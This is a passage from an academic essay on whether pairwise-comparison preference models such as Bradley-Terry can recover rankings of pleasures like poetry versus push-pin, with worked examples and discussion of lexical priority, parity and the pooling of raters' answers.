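The ranking might still be sound even if the gaps are hard to interpret. That depends on whether the choices fit the model. Suppose people choose poetry over push-pin 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and push-pin over dessert 75% of the time (3 to 1). Score gaps add up, so odds multiply, and the model implies that people will choose poetry over dessert at odds of 27 to 1, or about 96% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, perhaps because they think of different considerations in different comparisons, no set of scores can reproduce all three results.

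*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the model can match the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the odds for every pair equal one option's strength divided by the other's. One way to guarantee this is to draw the winning and losing options independently when assembling the data. That is sometimes possible with chatbot responses, where a developer can use one source of good answers and another of bad ones. If the developer makes the good answer by editing the bad one, the draws are no longer independent and the model may not fit. A researcher studying people's pleasures can't arrange which option wins, so they have to check whether the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C.

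With enough comparisons, fitting the model recovers the true choice probabilities if the model can match the data. Otherwise, fitting finds the closest approximation that a single score per option allows. "Closest" means the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average gives more weight to pairs that people compared more often.

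In the example, if people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict that they will choose poetry over push-pin 72% of the time, push-pin over dessert 57% of the time and poetry over dessert 78% of the time. Each prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points, though the order of poetry, then push-pin, then dessert looks sensible. But if the researcher asks about poetry and push-pin ten times as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting scores put dessert slightly above push-pin, even though people's preferences haven't changed and they still choose push-pin over dessert 75% of the time.

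More data cannot fix this. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on up to 131,072 artificial comparisons, some that fit Bradley-Terry and some that did not. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, but with the most data, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for data that fit and 6.6 for data that did not. A researcher who checked only whether the scores had converged would not notice the difference.

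Even when the model does fit, the comparisons have to link the options together. If people compare poems only with other poems and games only with other games, adding the same amount to every poem's score would not change any prediction about the recorded pairs, so the data cannot show whether poetry ranks above push-pin. Pukdee and colleagues call this linkage connectivity and measure it. In their experiments with artificial data, poor connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but good connectivity did not guarantee accuracy, because options with very similar scores are hard to put in order anyway.

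Some patterns of preference cannot be represented by a single score. A majority might choose poetry over music, a majority music over push-pin, and a majority push-pin over poetry. This is a Condorcet cycle, and whichever option is scored highest, a majority prefers another option to it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the options approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

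### Incomparability and parity

Any single score also assumes that, of two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Suppose a judge cannot choose between an evening of poetry and an evening of push-pin with friends. We can test whether she thinks them equally good by adding one more good poem to the poetry evening, so that she clearly prefers it to the original. If she thought the two original evenings equally good, she should prefer the improved poetry evening to push-pin. If she still cannot choose, she did not think the original evenings equally good, even though she preferred neither.

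Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. One explanation of a case like hers is incomparability, meaning that no relation of better, worse or equal holds between the options. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues for another explanation, *parity*, which is a fourth relation that can hold between comparable options. A dreadful evening of poetry is plainly worse than the push-pin evening, and a series of small improvements could turn it into the good evening of poetry. Chang finds it implausible that one small improvement could make two comparable things incomparable, so she concludes that the good evening is also comparable with push-pin. Since it is not better, worse or equal, she argues, it must be on a par.

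Critics reply that the argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. John Broome, for example, holds that it can be vague which of two options is better. Or the judge may be unsure which is better. Any of these explanations would leave her unable to choose, so the test shows that she does not treat the options as precisely equal, but not why.

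Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the term *preferential gap* for a pair of options when a person neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and conclude that a utility function can at best approximate what such people prefer.

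The approximation can be poor. Suppose the judge has to pick one option each time. She chooses the improved poetry evening over the original 99% of the time, but chooses each of them over push-pin only half the time. If she makes each comparison equally often, the best-fitting scores put push-pin halfway between the two poetry evenings. The model then predicts that she will choose the improved evening over push-pin, and push-pin over the original, 68% of the time in each case, although she has no preference in either comparison.

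A researcher who included all three options could see that the model fits badly. But the researcher could not tell why from forced choices alone, because the choices would look much the same if the judge had an ordinary ranking and found it easier to compare two evenings of poetry than poetry with push-pin.

Parity would also complicate the idea of an exchange rate. The judge might firmly refuse to trade an hour of poetry for three hours of push-pin, firmly agree to trade it for thirty, and be unable to decide over a wide range in between. A model with one score per option reduces that range to a single exchange rate.

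### Forced choices and reported indecision

Someone may be unable to choose because she cares about several things that favor different options. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call this *internal pluralism*. They studied how people want automated systems to make decisions such as who should receive a donated kidney. In their model, a person has several weighted priorities, each of which can supply evidence for one option or the other. The model totals the evidence for each option separately instead of netting it out. The person is indifferent if both totals are small, and conflicted if both are large and close together.

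Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the two options' totals. Suppose a judge is torn between poetry, because of what it means to her, and push-pin, because her friends will be there, and her totals are 0.50 and 0.45. For two limericks she hardly cares about, the totals might be 0.06 and 0.01. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so the model gives the same choice probabilities. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry is a special case of their model in which indifference and conflict never arise and what a person wants in one case never depends on what happens in others.

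People seem to feel conflict when they answer such questions. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts from an earlier study in which 20 people each talked through three kidney-allocation choices. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A forced-choice dataset would record that person's choice the same way as an easy one.

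Flanigan and Si tested how much this matters by simulating people who cared about five features of a potential recipient, using 40 different sets of weights for those features. When a simulated person was undecided but had to answer, she tossed a coin, went by her most important decisive priority, or picked the recipient most like herself. The learner assumed ordinary Bradley-Terry choices, and its estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. In 38 of the 40 runs, going by the most important priority led the learner to overestimate that priority's weight.

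Decisions based on these estimates were usually good. On average they lost between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake, though the worst single decision lost between 17% and 39% of the largest amount that could be at stake. This may be acceptable for someone who wants a system to make reasonable choices, but it is less reassuring for someone trying to recover a ranking of satisfactions, who needs to learn the weights themselves.

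Letting people report indecision made learning much more accurate. In one set of simulations with a moderate amount of indecision, a learner that used these reports brought the error in the weights below 0.05 (the maximum is 2) after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. Forced choices gave an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people in that condition followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34. "I can't decide" is informative because it shows that the evidence is either weak or nearly balanced, which rules out many possible weights. Having people say *why* they couldn't decide had almost no effect on the speed of learning.

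These results come from simulated people who report their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real respondents may claim to be undecided to avoid thinking. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the group's overall ranking, which hints at this. The learner also picked its questions to be as informative as possible, so reported indecision might help less in an ordinary survey with a fixed list of questions.

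Still, the results are a good reason to keep using pairwise comparisons. Much of the trouble comes from forcing people to choose one option, and established extensions of Bradley-Terry allow ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds ties to a method for training language models directly on comparisons. But counting a tie as half a win for each side, as the study of research proposals did, makes ten ties look the same as five wins each. Allowing ties also doesn't by itself distinguish equality from parity. To do that, a researcher would need to improve one option slightly and ask again.

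### Preferences over whole rules and whole lives

Allowing undecided answers does not help if the question leaves out something the person needs to know. Flanigan and Si give an example in which two goods are to be divided between Ann and Ben, and an egalitarian wants each of them to get one. Asking whether Ann should get the first good leaves out who is getting the second. She should get the first if Ben is getting the second, but not if she is getting the second herself. The egalitarian's reasons for and against giving Ann the first good cancel exactly across all the ways of allocating the second.

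Flanigan and Si call a priority like this *perfectly inseparable*, because what it favours in one case cannot be separated from what happens elsewhere. They prove that such priorities cannot be detected from choices about single cases. However many of these choices a researcher collects, the data fit equally well whether the person cares about equality a great deal or not at all. Suppose the person is almost entirely egalitarian but slightly favours her sister Ann. Her choices would show only the preference for Ann. A system that learned from them would give Ann both goods, which is nearly the worst outcome by the person's own standards.

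Preferences over ways of living may pose the same difficulty. This is an inference from Flanigan and Si's result, which concerns rules for making decisions, though they expect their main ideas to apply to other large sets of options. A judge with two free evenings might mainly want to spend one on poetry and one on push-pin, but also like push-pin slightly more. If she is asked which she would prefer on Tuesday, with no mention of Wednesday, she can only answer from that slight liking, and the fitted scores would favour push-pin on both evenings. Yet she might think a life without poetry far worse than a life without push-pin, and no question about a single evening would reveal this. If Mill was ranking whole modes of existence, as Beaumont proposes, hour-by-hour comparisons could miss his ranking in the same way.

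The parallel is not exact, because people usually know roughly what the rest of their week holds, and a survey can specify it: "You will be playing push-pin on Wednesday. What would you like to do on Tuesday?" Most preferences about how to live are also probably not perfectly inseparable, so single choices will carry some information about them. But a researcher could misread that information. A judge who chooses push-pin after a week of poetry may want variety, and a model that ignores the week will count her choice against poetry.

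Flanigan and Si suggest asking people what their priorities are and interpreting their choices in that light, which would bring the method closer to an interview. Asking about priorities cannot recover the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority from single-case choices, but a researcher can also ask people to compare whole weeks. The Bradley-Terry model works just as well with weeks as with hours. But the number of options grows quickly. Seven evenings of either poetry or push-pin can make 128 different weeks, and thirty evenings can make more than a billion different months. Researchers would have to choose a few to ask about, such as a month with no poetry, a month with a little and a month with nothing else, and let people answer that they cannot decide.

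## Testing whether one satisfaction outranks any amount of another

Ratings and Bradley-Terry scores are not much help in finding someone who would not give up an hour of poetry for any amount of push-pin, because researchers who use them usually assume a finite exchange rate. A more direct test is to keep offering more push-pin until the judge accepts. But the test has to stop at some amount, and a judge who has refused that much might still accept more.

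### Whether scores can represent lexical priority

Suppose Tom ranks options by how much poetry they contain and considers push-pin only to break ties. If the amounts can vary continuously, no way of giving each option a number will reproduce his ranking. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this in 1954, and *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) treats it as common knowledge.

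The proof starts with two evenings that contain the same amount of poetry, one with no push-pin and one with an hour of it. Tom prefers the evening with push-pin, so it must have a higher score, and every amount of poetry therefore has a gap between two scores. These gaps can't overlap, because an evening with more poetry has to score above every evening with less. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as amounts of poetry. But there are too few fractions, because all of them can be put in a list, and no list can contain every amount of poetry when the amounts form a continuous range. The scores Tom would need therefore don't exist.

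This matters less in practice, because a researcher records only a finite number of choices. If Tom's choices are consistent, numbering the options from worst to best gives scores that fit them all. A fixed exchange rate between poetry and push-pin will often fit them too. If poetry comes in whole hours and no option has more than 1,000 hours of push-pin, giving 1,001 points for each hour of poetry and one for each hour of push-pin reproduces Tom's ranking.

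If poetry comes in whole hours, a single score can represent lexical priority even when push-pin is unlimited. An option with *p* hours of poetry and *q* hours of push-pin gets a score of *p* + *q*/(*q* + 1). Each extra hour of poetry adds a full point, and any amount of push-pin adds less than one. So a perfect fit between single scores and a judge's choices is no evidence against lexical priority.

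### What a run of refusals can show

Suppose a judge refuses 1,000 hours of push-pin for one hour of poetry. She may give poetry lexical priority, as Tom does, and refuse any amount of push-pin, or she may be like Clara, who would accept anything over 5,000 hours. An offer of 5,001 hours would distinguish Tom from Clara, but someone else might hold out for a million. No finite list of refusals can therefore prove lexical priority, although a single reliable acceptance would refute it.

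A judge's refusals can put an upper bound on how often she would accept an offer, but only for the kind of offer she has seen. If she refuses 300 times in a row and her answers are independent, the 95% upper bound is the acceptance rate *s* at which 300 straight refusals would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *s*)^300 = 0.05 gives about 1%, so she might still accept one such offer in a hundred. Her answers probably aren't independent, though, since someone who remembers refusing the last fifty offers may refuse the next one out of habit. And if every offer was for 1,000 hours, the bound does not cover an offer of 2,000 hours.

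An acceptance needs checking too. If the judge presses the wrong button 1% of the time, she has a 95% chance of accepting at least one of the 300 offers by mistake. The researcher should repeat any offer she accepts. If she accepts it at least three times in ten further tries, slips are a poor explanation, because a 1% error rate would produce that result in only about one in 9,000 sets of ten tries.

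The researcher also has to vary the amount of poetry, since a judge who refuses every offer for an hour of it might trade a single line for a good game. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Value Superiority*, call lexical priority *strong superiority*, and call one good *weakly superior* to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Such a judge shows only weak superiority. Her attitude is arguably more sensible, since refusing all trade-offs looks unreasonable mainly when the difference in the more important thing is tiny, as Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) point out in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*.

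### How much push-pin a life can hold

Mill asked only whether judges would give up a pleasure for any quantity of another that their nature is capable of. Someone who lives for 80 years and is awake for 16 hours a day has 467,200 waking hours, so on this reading the offers don't need to go higher. A researcher who starts at one hour and keeps doubling the offer will pass that figure after 19 doublings. If a judge still refuses to give up that hour of poetry, her refusal meets Mill's condition, even if she would have accepted a million hours.

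Nobody can carry out the larger offers, so the judge has to imagine them, and it isn't clear what she should imagine. A life with 467,200 hours of push-pin has no room for meals, conversation or anything else. She might refuse it to keep those things, even if she doesn't rank poetry above push-pin. The researcher could add the push-pin to the end of a normal life, but then the offer includes more of it than human nature is capable of.

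Saunders takes Mill's clause to cover the limits of human attention as well as lifespan, and expects diminishing returns to limit the pleasure a lifetime of push-pin could give. He accepts that some readers will still find it implausible that five minutes of Shakespeare's sonnets could be better than all of it. But if push-pin stops being fun after 2,000 hours, 400,000 hours would give hardly any more pleasure than 2,000. Judges could then choose poetry over either amount without valuing poetry especially highly. Limiting the quantity to one life makes Mill's condition testable in principle, but may also make it fairly easy to meet.

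### Fitting several scores in order of priority

A researcher can also fit a model that allows for priorities and see whether it does better than a model with a single score. Hüyük and colleagues developed a method that takes the same input as Bradley-Terry but gives each option several scores, in order of importance. A less important score matters only when two options are about equal on every more important one.

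Each score has a tolerance, written ε, that defines "about equal". The probability that option A is significantly better than option B on a score *r* is

1/(1 + exp(−α(*r*(A) − *r*(B) − ε))),

where α sets how consistent the choices are. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with ε subtracted from the gap, so A is more likely than not to count as better only if it leads by more than ε. Exchanging A and B gives the probability that B is significantly better. The remaining probability is the chance that the difference is negligible, in which case the next score comes into play. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning on poetry and a 20% chance of a negligible difference there, and a 30% chance of winning on push-pin. The model then predicts that people will choose A with a probability of 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 76%.

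To fit the model, a computer repeatedly adjusts the scores and tolerances to make the recorded choices more probable. The researcher decides how many scores to fit but doesn't have to specify which consideration comes first. Long hierarchies are hard to recover because the lowest levels rarely affect a choice. When Hüyük and colleagues simulated someone with ten ranked scores, the fit stopped improving after seven.

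Hüyük and colleagues' first case study used simulated cancer patients and simulated experts. The experts' first priority was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count from falling below five, and their second was to keep the tumour small. After training on 1,000 comparisons of treatment histories, the model with two ranked scores predicted 92.4% (±2.7 points) of new comparisons correctly, a modest advantage over the single-score model's 89.1%. When the researchers instead generated the preferences from a single weighted score, the two models did equally well (96.9% and 97.0%), so allowing for priorities did no harm when there were none. The single-score model's accuracy in the first test might still have satisfied a researcher who cared only about prediction.

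The other case study used real decisions about who should receive a donated liver. Hüyük and colleagues derived about 2.45 million comparisons from US records of 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019, treating each allocation as a preference for the chosen patient over everyone else then waiting. They described each patient by *need*, based on how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and *benefit*, the extra days the patient would gain from one. In the single-score model, 1.6 days of benefit always made up for one day of need. The two-score model's more important score depended almost entirely on need, with a tolerance of about 64 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

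The fitted numbers don't quite support this. In the more important score, benefit also has a weight of 0.0001 per day, compared with 0.0139 for need. If one patient leads by 100 days of need, it would take about 5,000 extra days of benefit, or nearly 14 years, for another patient to bring the difference within the tolerance. The less important score would then favour the patient with the greater benefit. The 5,000-day figure is rough because the published weights are rounded. A model built to find priorities therefore returned a very steep exchange rate between need and benefit, and it would be difficult to tell from the records whether benefit's true weight is exactly zero.

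Hüyük and colleagues had an independent reason to believe in the priority, because the US system first offers an organ to patients according to how sick they are, and doctors can then decline it if they expect a more beneficial one. There are no comparable rules for choosing between poetry and push-pin.

Tolerances can also make preferences go round in a circle. Imagine a judge who ignores differences in poetry of up to ten minutes, and three evenings:

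| Evening | Poetry | Push-pin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Tuesday | 66 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Wednesday | 72 minutes | none |

She prefers Monday to Tuesday and Tuesday to Wednesday, because the poetry is about equal and she gets more push-pin. But she prefers Wednesday to Monday, because 12 minutes of poetry is too much to ignore. Hüyük and colleagues use an example like this to show that one score cannot always replace two. It is less clear that people really choose this way. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a rule with a tolerance in 1969 and found circular preferences like these in choices between gambles, but Goswami and colleagues report that later experiments have not conclusively confirmed them.

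Another approach learns the order of priorities from past choices alone, such as a shop's sales records. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) studies models in which the order can depend on circumstances, as it would for someone who puts poetry first when alone and push-pin first when friends visit. The paper proves that the number of examples needed grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of attributes, which makes the approach practical even for products with many attributes. But these models assume lexical priorities, so they can't show whether a person has them. The procedure would return the best-fitting lexical order even for someone who trades everything off.

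### Choosing the offers

The test depends heavily on which offers people see. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study people who give each feature of an option a fixed weight and add up the results. They treat predicting a person's choices and recovering her weights as separate goals.

If the researcher has no control over the questions, a model can predict people's choices accurately and still fail completely to recover their preferences, even when nobody makes mistakes. Ge and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which one option in every pair is better in all respects. In such a dataset, Tom and Clara would both choose two hours each of poetry and push-pin over one hour of each, and a researcher could predict any number of these choices perfectly without learning anything about either person's exchange rate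 between the two activities.

People's mistakes can help with this test, because their frequency shows how large the gap between two options is, provided that the mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model.

A researcher who can choose the questions does much better. Ge and colleagues prove that a learner can then recover the weights efficiently by asking questions that roughly halve the remaining possibilities. Suppose the weights for an hour of poetry and an hour of push-pin add up to 1. The researcher first offers the judge one hour of push-pin for one of poetry. If she refuses, poetry's weight is above a half, and the researcher raises the offer after each refusal to 3 hours, 7 hours, 15 hours and so on. After 19 refusals, she must value an hour of poetry above 524,287 hours of push-pin, which is more than a lifetime of push-pin. If her answers are noisy, the researcher can ask each question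 many times and use the majority answer.

However, a small error in the weights can cause a large error in the exchange rate. Weights of 0.999 and 0.9999 for poetry differ by less than 0.001, but they correspond to exchange rates of 999 and 9,999.

The procedure would also misdescribe Tom. As he keeps refusing, the estimate approaches a weight of 1 for poetry and 0 for push-pin, which would describe someone who doesn't care about push-pin. Goswami and colleagues call this a *dominant* preference, and note that researchers have had trouble telling it from a lexical one. An extra question could distinguish them by offering two evenings with the same amount of poetry, only one of which includes a game of push-pin. Tom will choose the evening with the game, while someone with a dominant preference will be indifferent.

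### People who say "never"

Some people refuse every trade that researchers offer them. Economists valuing nature ask how much people would pay to protect a species, or how much compensation they would accept for its loss, and some respondents say no sum would be enough. Clive Spash and Nick Hanley surveyed people about biodiversity in the 1990s and classed a sizeable minority as having lexical preferences.

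Such answers are hard to interpret. A respondent may have strict priorities, object to the question, or be using a simple rule to save effort. Goswami and colleagues say that researchers often regard lexical choice as this sort of mental shortcut. In studies of health care, some researchers delete answers that look lexical because their statistical models require smooth trade-offs. That may make it easier to estimate an average exchange rate, but it removes the answers that would count as evidence against there being one.

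A *protected value* is one that people say they would not trade for anything else. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* describes a 2000 study in which the psychologist Jonathan Baron and his colleague Leshner asked people whether trade-offs would be acceptable in various scenarios. When people thought that something should never be allowed, Baron and Leshner asked them to imagine cases where it would be acceptable. People then expressed fewer protected values. Baron and Leshner concluded that these values are "strong opinions, weakly held". One explanation is that people say "never" because they haven't thought of an exception.

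This is a good reason not to take a flat refusal at face value. If a judge says that no amount of push-pin could replace poetry, the researcher should ask the judge to think of an exception before recording that poetry has lexical priority.

But the result doesn't apply directly to Mill's judges. Protected values are often moral rules, and Mill wanted judges to set aside feelings of moral obligation. The reason for the exception also matters. If a judge would give up an hour of poetry for a long game of push-pin that saves a friendship, she has traded poetry for friendship, which may be a higher satisfaction too. Her choice refutes the priority of poetry over push-pin only if she accepts the trade for the fun of the game alone. And some people may give up a firm preference just because an experimenter pressed them for an exception.

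### Haydn and the oyster

A thought experiment can offer choices that no survey could make realistic. In Crisp's choice between Haydn's life and an oyster's, the oyster has only the most basic pleasures but can live for as long as the chooser likes. Haydn lived for 77 years, so an oyster with a millionth as much pleasure per year would have had more pleasure in total after 77 million years. A person who cares only about the total amount of pleasure should then choose the oyster, but many people would still choose Haydn.

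Averaging pleasure over time would favour Haydn, but Saunders points out that it would also have the absurd result that one second as Haydn is better than a hundred years as a composer almost as gifted. He appeals instead to the higher quality of Haydn's pleasures.

However, if the difference in quality has a finite exchange rate, a long enough oyster life still outweighs Haydn's. If each unit of Haydn's pleasure is worth a thousand units of the oyster's, the two lives are equal in value after the oyster has lived 77 billion years. A person who would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lives has to think either that no quantity can make up for the gap in quality, which Saunders allows for extreme pairs, or that the value of the oyster's life levels off.

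Choosing Haydn's life over the oyster's is weak evidence of a ranking. Nobody can picture 77 million years, let alone 77 billion, so people may be responding to "a very long time" and ignoring the number. They may also choose Haydn because living as an oyster doesn't seem like a way for *them* to go on living, which would be a reason to refuse it even if the oyster's pleasures were excellent.

### A chain from poetry to push-pin

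Some philosophers think superiority of this kind is impossible for a more general reason. A series of pleasures could start with reading a great poem and end with a game of push-pin, with lesser poems, limericks and board games in between, each only slightly worse than the one before. Jesper Ryberg argues that if one great poem is better than any number of games of push-pin, then somewhere in the series one pleasure must be better than any number of the next. That seems hard to believe, since neighbouring pleasures differ only slightly.

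Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities*, show that Ryberg's conclusion doesn't follow. They use an artificial example with three items, which might be a great poem worth 5, a limerick worth 3 and a game of push-pin worth 2. Each further item of the same type adds half as much value as the one before. Two games are worth 3, three are worth 3.5, and no number of games is worth as much as 4, so one great poem is better than any number of games. Yet no item is better than every possible number of the next item down, because three limericks are worth 5.25, more than the poem, and three games are worth more than one limerick.

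This is a problem for a researcher who hopes to avoid enormous offers by working along the series in small steps. The judge would accept three limericks for a poem and three games for a limerick. By multiplying the two rates, the researcher would infer that she would accept nine games for a poem. But nine games are worth only 3.99 to her, and she would turn down any number of games for a poem.

The example still contains milder breaks. Two great poems are worth 7.5, and limericks never add up to more than 6, so two poems are better than any number of limericks. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that such breaks are unavoidable. If the first item in a series is even weakly superior to the last, some item must be weakly superior to the next, provided that the judge can compare all the options and her preferences never go in a circle. They accept that someone could take this as a reason to reject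 superiority altogether.

Avoiding a sharper break also means giving up independence, the principle that replacing one thing in a collection with another at least as good never makes the collection worse. The judge in the example violates this principle because she would give up one limerick for three games but not three limericks for nine games.

*Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato, 2026) shows that independence rules out, for example, the moderate view that ten poems are better than any number of games but 50 games are at least as good as one poem. If we replace the ten poems one at a time with 50 games each, independence implies that no replacement makes the collection worse. The resulting 500 games must then be at least as good as the ten poems, which contradicts the moderate view. Anyone who accepts independence must therefore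 hold either that a single poem is better than any number of games or that enough games can outweigh any number of poems.

A defender of lexical priority can accept a sharp break in the series and say where it comes, perhaps where a pleasure stops drawing on intellect or imagination. But pleasures don't divide neatly in that way, since a limerick takes some imagination and push-pin takes a little thought. The defender can also reject the assumption that a judge can compare every pair in the series. Cato mentions dropping this assumption as a subject for further research, and doing so would suit people who can't choose between quite different pleasures.

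Riley would not want to rely on the 5, 3 and 2 example, since he thinks a real difference in quality has to be infinite. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that he is assuming that values simply add up. They are right that superiority doesn't require infinite value, but Riley's resistance is understandable. If push-pin ranks below poetry only because each further game is less fun and the total pleasure has a ceiling, Bentham could agree with the ranking, since the two pleasures need not differ in kind.

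A researcher could test whether diminishing returns explain a judge's refusals of very large offers by offering her the same trade from different starting points. Suppose she gives up a limerick for three games of push-pin when she has played none that month. If she wants thirty games for it after playing a hundred, diminishing returns probably explain the refusals. If she still accepts three, yet refuses any number of games for a great poem, boredom with push-pin is a much less likely explanation.

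## Choosing the judges and pooling their answers

Researchers who collect preference data usually get a few answers each from many people, some of whom know much less about poetry than others. Suppose 100 raters each say once whether they would prefer an hour of poetry or an hour of push-pin. Twenty of them know both, and 19 of those (95%) choose poetry. The other 80 know only push-pin, and 24 of them (30%) choose poetry. In total, 43 raters choose poetry and 57 choose push-pin.

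A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the answers puts push-pin ahead by 0.28, but one fitted only to the experienced raters' answers puts poetry ahead by 2.9. The researcher would see no sign of this difference in the pooled data, because with only two options the model fits any split perfectly. The pooled ranking also depends on who is recruited, since poetry comes out ahead only if at least 31 of the 100 raters know both satisfactions.

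### What pooling computes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but that the model does not receive as input. Here the hidden context is the raters' experience. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

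They prove that when context is hidden, standard preference learning ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give any option any score. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model adjusts the scores until each option's predicted wins match its actual wins, so options that win more often overall get higher scores.

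Borda count is the same as a majority vote when there are two options, but it can overrule the majority when there are three. Suppose 55 people prefer push-pin to poetry and poetry to dessert, while 45 prefer poetry to dessert and dessert to push-pin. Push-pin beats each of the others by 55 to 45. But everyone prefers poetry to dessert, so poetry wins 72.5% of its comparisons, compared with 55% for push-pin, and gets the highest score. If the researcher drops dessert from the list, push-pin comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to follow majorities among the known defects that preference learning inherits from Borda count.

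Raters can also exploit the rule by lying. If the 55 push-pin players all claim to prefer dessert to poetry, poetry's average falls to 45% and push-pin ranks first.

Borda count barely reflects how much people care. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method can always rank options by their average value to people using comparisons alone. Averaging numerical ratings would produce that ranking, but only if one person's 8 meant the same as another's.

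They do find that the learned order generally matches the order of average values when hidden context disturbs every option in the same way. Raters' lapses of attention might work like this. Inexperience doesn't, because it distorts people's view of poetry but not of push-pin.

### Learning a range instead of a score

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, *distributional preference learning*, gives each option a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

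P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*. A wide range means that people's answers about an option conflict. Another version spreads the probability over a fixed list of scores, so it can represent two camps, one that loves poetry and one that doesn't.

The method was tested on comparisons of chatbot responses. Some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and the model had no information about which instruction each rater had followed. When the bell-curve version was trained on each half of the data separately, differences between responses accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores, compared with 53% when it was trained on the combined data. The method had therefore detected that relevant information was missing from the combined data.

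They also made the ranking more cautious by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the ordinary single-score model ranked the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The cautious ranking that used the fixed list of scores did so 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

Poetry has a wide range largely because most of the raters don't know it. Scoring it cautiously, near the bottom of that range, would be a mistake because it would penalise poetry for the raters' inexperience.

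The ranges are also hard to determine, because reproducing the 43% in the example only requires the gap between the two means to be 0.18 times the combined spread. The gap could be 0.18 with a spread of 1, or 1.8 with a spread of 10. Asking about more options helps, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more options, not just pairwise comparisons. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers how apparent disagreement may come from lasting differences between people, from indecision that forced choices conceal, or from both. Asking each person the same question several times, and recording who answered, would help to distinguish these causes.

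Some later methods model groups of raters separately. *AllotNet* (2026), which concerns judgements about humanitarian aid, learns several sets of weights and combines them using recorded background information. For poetry, the useful background would be whether a rater had read any. Other researchers change how the answers are combined. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that the fitting rule determines which voting rule a model learns, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving each group influence in proportion to its share of the population. In the example, that would give four-fifths of the influence to people who have never read a poem. These methods describe disagreement better than a single score does, but someone still has to decide whose answers count.

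### Three tests of competence

Mill's answer is to count only competent judges. If the researcher drops the 80 raters who don't know poetry, support for poetry rises to 95%. This is evidence only if the researcher picks the judges without looking at what they prefer. Testing judges for exposure, discrimination and consistency looks neutral in this sense.

*Exposure* is the easiest to measure. The researcher could require, for example, 200 hours each of poetry and push-pin. But a bored pupil can sit through the poetry without enjoying any of it, and Mill wanted judges who could appreciate both pleasures. Raising the requirement to 2,000 hours would exclude the pupil, but also nearly everyone else who doesn't already love poetry.

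It can also be unclear what counts as exposure. Schaupp (2013), in *Books before Chocolate?*, mentions a movement among deaf people to define deafness and sign language as part of their own culture, which someone might prefer to hearing culture. She thinks Mill would reject the claim that it is preferable because the people making it have not experienced both deafness and hearing. The same rule would disqualify most hearing people. People who have lived both ways could still judge, but someone who loses their hearing at fifty experiences deafness differently from someone who grew up in a signing family.

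*Discrimination* means noticing differences that others miss. A researcher might show people a poem and a copy with one line altered, and ask which is the original. This test is fair, but a careful proofreader could pass it without enjoying poetry. If the researcher asks which version is *better*, someone has to decide the right answer beforehand, and the people chosen as judges will be those who share that person's taste.

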